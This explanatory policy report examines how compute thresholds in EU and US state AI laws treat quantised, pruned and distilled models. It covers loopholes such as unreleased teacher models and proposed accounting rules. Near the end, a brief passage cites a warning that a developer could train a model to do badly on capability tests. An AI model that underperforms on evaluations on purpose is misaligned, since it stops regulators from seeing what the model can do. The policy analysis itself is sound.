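US Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The April draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly query and copy American models, then consider sanctions, which could include adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The Straits Times reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to consider the draft the following week. The House committee on China separately proposed treating such copying as industrial espionage and referring cases to the Justice Department.

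According to Caixin Global's summary, a presidential memorandum of 5 June told government agencies to work with private companies to protect models from malicious distillation. The September report by the NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies on detecting distillation, altering responses and sharing information, but imposed no penalties.

The strongest measure now in force is a Commerce Department rule on chips. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for arrangements that would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Chinese developers had used such centres to access Nvidia processors without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to people familiar with the matter. The rule could delay the release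 of GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

The rule applies whether or not a company distils, but it could also make distillation less useful. Anthropic argues that distilling at this scale requires advanced chips, because a developer who has collected millions of answers still needs the computing power to train a large model on them.

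## How the laws count compressed and distilled models

Several laws place extra duties on developers of AI models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Quantising or pruning a model doesn't reduce this amount, because the training has already happened. The laws differ on how much of a teacher model's computation counts towards the total for a student model distilled from it.

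### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Regulators want to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone has tested them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains why training compute suits this purpose. Training any model requires compute, and more compute generally produces a more capable model. Compute is also measurable, so a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

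The article treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. It also notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. According to Epoch AI, these omissions made little difference when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. The omissions matter more now that developers rely on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

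### The thresholds

| Law | Threshold, FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving its compute estimate and the method behind it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

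Providers of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still have some duties in the EU, including compliance with copyright law. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images.

The three state laws share a template. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains for California. Its developer must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

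New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed Illinois bill, a version from before the signing, defines a frontier model the same way as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted version closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds.

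Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It left unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted toward that threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

### What goes into the total

The EU has the broadest rule. Its threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, extends this to work meant to make the model more capable before its release. Its examples include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. A developer who uses a teacher model to write training text for a student model therefore has to count the computation used to write it. The rule probably also covers a teacher that supplies probabilities instead of text, since the purpose is the same.

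The recital does not mention the computation used to train the teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) concludes that the Act does not address distillation. If a company trained a teacher only to distil it, a regulator could argue that the company did so to enhance the student's capabilities. The argument is much weaker if the company trained the teacher to sell access to it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes, so a court would have to settle a dispute by interpreting the Act itself.

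The state laws have a narrower list. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" toward the total. California and Illinois use almost the same words. None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data or a teacher. A regulator might argue that a teacher supplying probabilities during the student's training is part of the training run, but would find it hard to stretch the definition to the teacher's own training.

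Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that building them can take a lot of computation, which the usual measure of pre-training plus post-training also leaves out. The EU's wording may be broad enough to include this computation.

### When another company changes the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

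Quantisation after training uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute, and pruning followed by retraining usually does too. Nvidia's 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a third would be 2.4 × 10^23. Retraining the pruned 8-billion-parameter version, Minitron, took about 4.5 × 10^21, or 7.3 × 10^21 including the teacher's passes over the text, which is about 1% of the original compute. If another company had done the same work, it would not have become a provider under this rule.

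In New York, the duties apply to a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or started training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The most natural reading counts only the computing power the developer uses itself, so a company that spends 10^22 FLOP pruning another firm's model would have no duties, even though more than 10^26 FLOP went into the model. The law could also be read the opposite way, because its definition of a frontier model adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in later modifications. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

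In New York and Illinois, a developer that releases a compressed version of its own frontier model must publish a new transparency report if that version is "substantially modified". A large developer decides for itself what qualifies and must explain in its safety framework how it decides. A 4-bit version has nearly the same abilities as the original, so a developer could reasonably treat it as the same model. But some 4-bit versions refuse far fewer harmful requests, which is a good reason to count them as substantially modified.

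### The distillation clause New York dropped

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered some distilled models. It defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. According to JD Supra, the bill treated knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That would have included training on the larger model's written answers as well as on its output probabilities.

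The 2026 amendment removed this clause when it repealed the original article and substituted a definition that does not mention distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirm that the final version leaves out distilled models.

The old clause would not have covered many small student models anyway. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^25 FLOP of training costs $7 million to $10 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 5 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on roughly 30 to 40 trillion tokens, about as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen 3.

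### One student under three counting rules

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^12 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. The company then trains a student with 3 × 10^10 parameters to match the teacher's probabilities on 10^13 tokens. The student's own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher over the student's text takes

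2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

about 11 times as much as training the student.

| What the total includes | Total, FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Plus the teacher's passes over the student's text | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Plus the teacher's training | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The total for the same student varies by a factor of more than 100. The first row most likely applies under the state laws, or at most the second, so the student is not a frontier model in any of the three states. The second row most likely applies under the EU's rule, which puts the student above the EU threshold.

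Buying answers from a hosted model gives a very different result. Suppose another company has already trained a model of the student's size on 10^13 tokens of ordinary text and then fine-tunes it on 5 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. Five billion is realistic, since DeepSeek's 800,000 examples for R1's students would total 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 each.

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
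| Training the starting model | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating the answers | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 9.0 × 10^20 |
| Total | 1.81 × 10^24 |

Counting the compute used to generate the answers raises the total by less than 1%, so the student stays well below both thresholds. The buyer would need about 4 trillion tokens of answers to reach 10^25 FLOP. Generating 1.5 trillion tokens, the highest estimate for the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, would add only 3 × 10^24 FLOP with a teacher of this size.

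This student would pass a threshold only if its total included the compute used to train the teacher. Including all of that compute would be hard to justify, because thousands of customers buy answers from the same model, and each of them would appear to have used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Four kinds of compressed model

The table shows how the laws treat four models. The original, or teacher, took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the two students are the ones in the example. "Covered" means that the model itself counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU or a frontier model in the states.

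| Model | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | New York's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Pruned and retrained copy | Covered, because the original training still counts | Covered, for the same reason | Probably covered |
| Student trained on probabilities | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered if its compute cost exceeded $5 million |
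| Student trained on purchased answers | Not covered unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Covered if its compute cost exceeded $5 million |

Clark estimates that the student trained on probabilities would have cost $1.3 million to $1.8 million, or $15 million to $22 million with the teacher's passes included. Whether the 2025 bill covered it would therefore also have depended on the counting rule. The New York State Senate's text defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used in training a model, which leaves open whether the teacher's passes count. The student trained on purchased answers would have fallen below $5 million either way.

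A model can be covered even when no company is responsible for it in its current form. If a hobbyist quantises a downloaded frontier model, the copy's training compute still exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but the hobbyist is not a provider under the one-third rule or, on the natural reading, a frontier developer. The original developer has duties for the version it released, but nobody clearly has a duty to test the hobbyist's version.

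### Hidden teachers

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways a developer can use distillation to stay below a compute threshold. It can use a teacher below the threshold to train a student that would otherwise have needed more compute than the threshold allows. Or it can train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold.

The second approach depends on whether a law applies to unreleased models. Harned points out that the EU Act covers only AI that a company puts on the EU market or into service there, so it might not cover a teacher kept elsewhere. It might still cover the student. The Commission can judge high-impact capabilities from benchmarks and other technical tools, whatever the compute. And if the compute for the teacher's passes over the training text counts toward the student's total, it alone may put the student past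 10^25 FLOP, as in the example.

In New York and Illinois, a company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer even if it doesn't release the model. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These laws therefore cover an unreleased teacher model, but a student model distilled from it can still be sold without its own transparency report.

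The compute savings from distillation are less certain. Pistillo and Villalobos put them at up to tenfold, partly because student models can be a tenth of their teacher's size. But a smaller student doesn't necessarily match its teacher. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, so tenfold is better understood as an upper limit than as a typical figure.

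### Proposed fixes

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. Or they could lower the threshold for distilled models tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the US. Under the second remedy, the student in the example, at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would be covered in the EU but not in the US.

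Both remedies need a definition of a distilled model. Many web pages contain chatbot answers, so a rule that sets no minimum amount of chatbot text in the training data could cover almost any new model. But a high minimum could miss a student model that learned a great deal from a few billion tokens of such text.

They make a similar proposal for fine-tuning, which they would count only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute^(−0.15). A 2% reduction in loss, the smallest they consider statistically reliable, then takes

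0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more. They want to separate disguised retraining from the ordinary fine-tuning that tens of thousands of people do, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

Reasoning traces are a difficult case for the proposal's assumption that light fine-tuning rarely adds general ability. In the example, fine-tuning on purchased answers takes 0.05% of the original compute, yet DeepSeek's student models became strong at competition mathematics after training on a similar amount of text. A model can improve greatly at one ability while its average loss changes only slightly.

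*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, including failed branches, synthetic data and the training of a teacher model. It would exempt open resources the developer gets for free, partly because the compute behind them is often impossible to establish and partly because everyone else can use them too. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, to stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free.

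Under these rules, the compute counted for a student model depends on where its teacher came from. A company that trained its own teacher would count 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the student in the example. A company that downloaded another developer's open-weight teacher would count 2.2 × 10^25, since it still has to run the teacher. A company that bought a teacher's answers would count an estimate of the compute used to produce them.

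Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. This would avoid penalising developers for safety work, but some cases would be hard to classify. For example, distilling a model to remove a dangerous ability, as Lee and colleagues did, might also make it cheaper to run.

They recommend a separate cost threshold, partly because a developer knows what it paid a supplier but not always how much compute the supplier used. A cost threshold would not help much with purchased answers, since 5 billion tokens cost $75,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million.

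The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of major technology companies, proposed a much narrower way of counting compute in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, who criticise the proposal, it would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and recomputation. In the example, this would probably give 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. One can reasonably argue for leaving out recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation to save memory, because it adds operations without improving the model. The argument does not apply to the teacher, which improves the student directly.

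### Who could check the numbers

| Rule | Result for the student trained on probabilities | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum: end-to-end training only | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | The developer, or outsiders if the model's size and training tokens are public |
| Casper and colleagues: all project compute | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP if the company trained the teacher | An auditor with access to the company's records |
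| Pistillo and Villalobos: cover students of large teachers | Covered | Someone who knows which teacher the developer used and how much compute trained it |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: tenfold lower threshold | Covered in the EU only | Someone who can establish that the developer used distillation |

The narrowest rule is the easiest to check. Outsiders can often estimate an open-weight model's training compute from its published size and token count, but they usually can't do this for a closed teacher model, such as Meta's Muse Spark.

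Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to file itemised reports, with reasons for each estimate and exemption, which auditors could check much as they check financial accounts. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, but only if they are above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company that wrongly leaves out its teacher model's compute and reports a total below the threshold would not have to hire an auditor who could find the mistake.

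Unauthorised distillation is the hardest case to verify. The student model's developer has a reason to hide that it bought the teacher model's answers, and false accounts keep those purchases out of its ordinary invoices. The teacher's owner has records of the requests but can't see which answers the developer used for training. A regulator would need records from both companies, which may be in different countries.

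## Does compression defeat compute thresholds?

A student model can fall below a compute threshold even if its teacher was far above it, and a hobbyist can share a quantised frontier model without clearly taking on any legal duties. This suggests an argument against compute thresholds:

1. Lawmakers use thresholds to bring models with dangerous capabilities under regulation.
2. Thresholds identify those models by their training compute.
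3. Compression puts the same capabilities into models below the threshold, or into copies that nobody supervises.
4. A rule that misses those models fails.
5. Therefore, compute thresholds fail.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true. Each is partly true, and how much the argument weakens the case for a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose.

### Rules about developers

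Many duties in these laws concern how a company behaves rather than what a particular model can do. A large frontier developer in California has to publish a safety framework even if its models turn out to be harmless. Selling a small distilled model alongside a large one doesn't release the company from that duty.

But a company takes on these duties only if it trains a model above the threshold. A company that gets all the performance it needs by distilling other developers' models may never do so. The objection therefore holds only for companies that train their own frontier models.

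### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter, not as the only way to identify dangerous models. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. If the tests showed that a model was safe, its developer could drop any unnecessary precautions.

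They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. In the simplest statistical model, the correlations multiply, so three correlations of 0.8 would leave a correlation of only 0.51 between compute and risk.

Heim and Koessler still prefer compute because capability tests can't begin until a model exists. At the rental price they assume, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so small developers rarely reach either threshold. Cloud companies could in principle verify a developer's compute figures without seeing the model, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves.

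Hooker (2024) makes the fullest case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Better data, distillation, tools and longer context can improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Safety training can make one model much less risky than another trained with the same compute.

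Hooker also argues that nobody can predict what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but many specific abilities improve erratically. No government has explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Her example is biology models, for which Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. One model exceeded it sixfold but did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

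Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws heavily on Hooker, who led the AI company's research lab, so the two sources are not independent. It adds that risk depends on how people use a model. The same model's errors matter less in a search of a historical archive than in a summary of a hospital patient's notes. Cohere also warns that thresholds may encourage developers to hold down training compute and improve their models in other ways.

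Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because she often compares models by their number of parameters, while the laws' thresholds are based on training compute. Llama-3-8B has a thirty-fifth of Gopher's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 50 times as much text, so it took more compute (about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher). Training small models on much more text, known as overtraining, explains part of their progress, but it doesn't help a developer avoid a threshold.

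Distillation and reasoning training do help. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

This weakens one of Heim and Koessler's main claims, that a developer can't reduce training compute without also reducing capability. Their claim applies to a fixed architecture and training method, but distillation changes the method. They also wrote before DeepSeek showed how much small models can learn from reasoning traces.

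Treating the threshold as a first filter therefore answers only part of the criticism. Later tests can clear a large but harmless model that exceeds the threshold, but the law doesn't require anyone to test a small but dangerous model that stays below it.

Suppose regulators test only models above the compute threshold, and the tests detect 80% of the dangerous ones. If 90% of dangerous models are above the threshold, regulators detect 72% of all dangerous models. If distillation reduces the share above the threshold to 40%, they detect only 32%, and even perfect tests would detect only 40%.

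### Computation after training

A developer or user can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that current thresholds do not cover this computation. Compression reduces the computation each attempt needs, so a weak student can sometimes make up for its mistakes by trying more often.

Suppose a teacher with 10^12 active parameters solves a task 60% of the time, and a student with 3 × 10^10 parameters solves it 5% of the time. With n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

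1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. The teacher needs three attempts to pass 90%, and the student needs 45. By the 2N rule, the student's attempts cost 33 times less each if the answers are equally long, so it uses less than half as much computation in total. The user must be able to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if the task is to break into a test computer but hard if it is to design a working toxin.

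*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. But the gains may level off, and a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. Regulators also can't simply add inference to the training total, because the result would depend on how each customer uses the model.

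### What ends up below the threshold

A quantised frontier model stays above the compute threshold. It goes unsupervised only because people who modify a downloaded model usually have no duty to test it.

Distillation can produce a model below the compute threshold, but the student may trail its teacher on the hardest tasks. DeepSeek's small student models were strong at mathematics but bad at using tools. Kimi K3, which US agencies say Moonshot trained partly on Claude's answers, was far behind the leading US models at exploiting browser flaws. If a dangerous task requires abilities that only the best models have, small students will probably acquire them late.

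A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous if it is capable enough to help someone do serious harm, and last year's best model may already have been that capable. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that people can still carry out several kinds of harmful campaign with the compute that current limits allow.

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored computing clusters, and any model that developers can train below the threshold must be safe. Distillation undermines the second condition. Its effect is delayed, but a fixed threshold does nothing to prevent it.

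### When duties on the teacher are enough

A law that does not cover a student model may still have covered its teacher. If the developer tests the teacher thoroughly before release, with its refusals removed, the results also roughly indicate what its copies and most of its students can do. A developer that finds a dangerous ability can keep the weights private, restrict the answers it sells and warn the people who need to prepare.

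This protection fails if the teacher comes from a country with no such law, or if its training stayed below the threshold. It is also weak if the teacher is open-weight, because the developer can test the model before release but can't control what others distil from it afterwards. A student may surpass its teacher at one dangerous task if the student's developer adds reinforcement learning for that task.

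Even without these gaps, a rule can miss some dangerous models and still be useful. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. Whether compute fails as a proxy depends on the rule's purpose.

### Three purposes of a threshold

Governments might use a compute threshold to learn of new dangerous capabilities early, limit their spread, or establish who is responsible for a model. Compression affects these uses very differently.

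Compression does little to prevent early detection of new abilities. A new ability usually appears first in a model from one of the largest spenders, for the reasons Pilz and colleagues gave, and a small student model can learn it only after a teacher model has it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that new risks will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI also expects this pattern to continue, though it has doubts about how regulators count compute.

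The threshold still has to be low enough to catch the first model with the new ability, which may not be the largest. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, was meant to cover the next generation of frontier models, but it would have applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of compute. Policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the first o1 models would probably have escaped it.

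Compression most undermines attempts to limit the spread of a capability. Requiring developers to test and report on a teacher model doesn't stop anyone from distilling it, and once a good student model's weights are public, people can copy them indefinitely. A threshold could slow this spread only if it led the original developer to withhold the teacher's weights or protect its outputs. Other developers might still reach the same capability independently.

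Records of training compute can identify who built the original model, which may help courts decide who is responsible for harm caused by a compressed version. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that judges could treat high training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. Quantisation doesn't change these records, but they don't settle whether the original developer should answer for changes that a stranger made.

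Distillation makes compute much less useful as evidence, because the developer of a student model could claim that nobody would have expected such a small training run to produce a dangerous model. A court could answer that anyone who trains a model on a frontier model's solutions to hacking problems should expect it to get better at hacking. But the court would need evidence of where the training data came from, which a compute figure doesn't provide.

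### A fixed threshold or a rising one

Compression also makes it harder to decide how a threshold should change over time. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball presents this as a dilemma. If the threshold stays fixed, the law will cover more of the industry as computing gets cheaper. If regulators raise it to follow the frontier, smaller developers will soon build models with the abilities that once justified regulation, and the law won't cover them.

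He adds that compute is a poor basis for regulation because companies already want to use less of it. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though larger ones face stricter rules. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of its parameters.

Forecasts support his concern about a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median estimates that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10^26, with the number of models growing faster each year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead describes 10^26 FLOP as a threshold meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

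The harm from covering more models depends on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that duties such as registration do little harm when they apply to the wrong company, because they only add some paperwork. Regulators could register 81 models much more easily than test them all in depth. The burden on industry is also smaller than the number of models suggests if a few companies make most of them.

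Whether it is safe to raise the threshold depends on the type of danger. Hacking is partly a contest between attackers and defenders, so an old model becomes less of a threat once defenders have used better ones to fix the flaws it can find. Heim and Koessler say that regulators could raise the threshold if society becomes better at handling the risks. Instructions for making a toxin, by contrast, remain dangerous after newer models appear, so Ball's objection to a rising threshold is much stronger for that kind of danger.

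Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies to talk to the government, but he objects to using them for costly or lasting rules. He prefers updating existing laws and developing voluntary testing standards, partly because he thinks the largest companies already take safety seriously. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, disputes this last point, claiming that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

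### Comparing the alternatives

Suppose a small company publishes a student model with 30 billion parameters that matches last year's frontier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. It took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, not counting its teacher. At 4.25 bits per weight it takes up 16 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB graphics card. The table compares five ways to deal with it.

| Approach | Does it catch this student? | What it misses | Main cost |
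|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^24 FLOP | Yes, if the developer reports honestly | Later students that need less compute | Covers many ordinary small models |
| Capability tests | Yes, if someone tests it before release | Untested models and hidden abilities | Skilled testers |
| Rules for large developers | No, because the company is small | Small companies, universities and some foreign developers | Extra work on low-risk projects |
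| Duties on hosts | Only when people rent computers to train or run it | People who use their own machines | Checks on honest customers |
| Preparation in society | It reduces the harm, whoever made the model | Threats with no good defence | Money and years of work |

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would affect many harmless models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card, took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train if Alibaba used all 36 trillion tokens. At the compute prices Heim and Koessler use, training a model to the new threshold would cost $700,000. *Small models, big threats* compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns with that needed for common business and academic work, and concluded that simply lowering the limits would disrupt much of the legitimate work.

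Some proposals go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the thresholds in several proposed international agreements. The strictest would regulate training from 10^22 FLOP, about $7,000 of compute, and ban it above 10^24, so this student would be illegal. Two others start regulating at 10^25 and would not cover it. Any fixed number would also soon be out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could make the same student with 6 × 10^23 FLOP a year later.

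Capability tests measure the danger much more directly than compute does. EU law already lets the Commission use benchmarks to classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. But Heim and Koessler warn that proving a model lacks an ability is hard, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. Regulators also need a way to choose which of the thousands of open-weight models to test. One option is to run a cheap automatic test on any model that many people download, then examine the high scorers more closely. That would find this student only after people had downloaded it.

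Hooker suggests replacing the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts each year. Regulators would rank models on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. This would make the workload more predictable, but it could miss this kind of student. A model that matches last year's frontier may no longer be in the top 10%, even though it is just as dangerous as last year's best model.

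*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. A law could identify these developers by revenue or total spending on AI and cover everything they do, including the small models they distil from larger ones. No one would then have to decide how much of the larger model's compute to count toward the smaller one.

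This would work well if a large company had made the student, but it would fail here. Total spending is at least harder to hide than one model's compute, because a company can't reduce it by distilling. Regulating the company also doesn't guarantee that it acts safely. ARI claims that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The claim is probably about US law, since the EU does require providers to reduce systemic risks.

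If cloud companies had to check customers who rent large amounts of computing power, they could notice someone training this student model from scratch. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed, so that training would occupy 1,000 A100s for more than nine weeks. But fine-tuning an existing model on 5 billion tokens of purchased answers takes only about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Eight A100s could do that in about four days, and it would look like an ordinary commercial job.

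Cloud companies could also refuse to run the finished student model for suspicious customers. That would hinder large campaigns but not someone with a single graphics card, and checking what customers do with a model would reduce honest users' privacy.

Of the five approaches, only preparation helps regardless of where the student came from or who runs it. Software companies can fix flaws before the student's users exploit them, though old equipment may never get the fixes. The people who pay for this work usually didn't create the risk. Preparation also requires early warning. A compute threshold can still help provide it by requiring the largest developers to test for the ability and report it when it first appears, perhaps a year before a student like this one exists.
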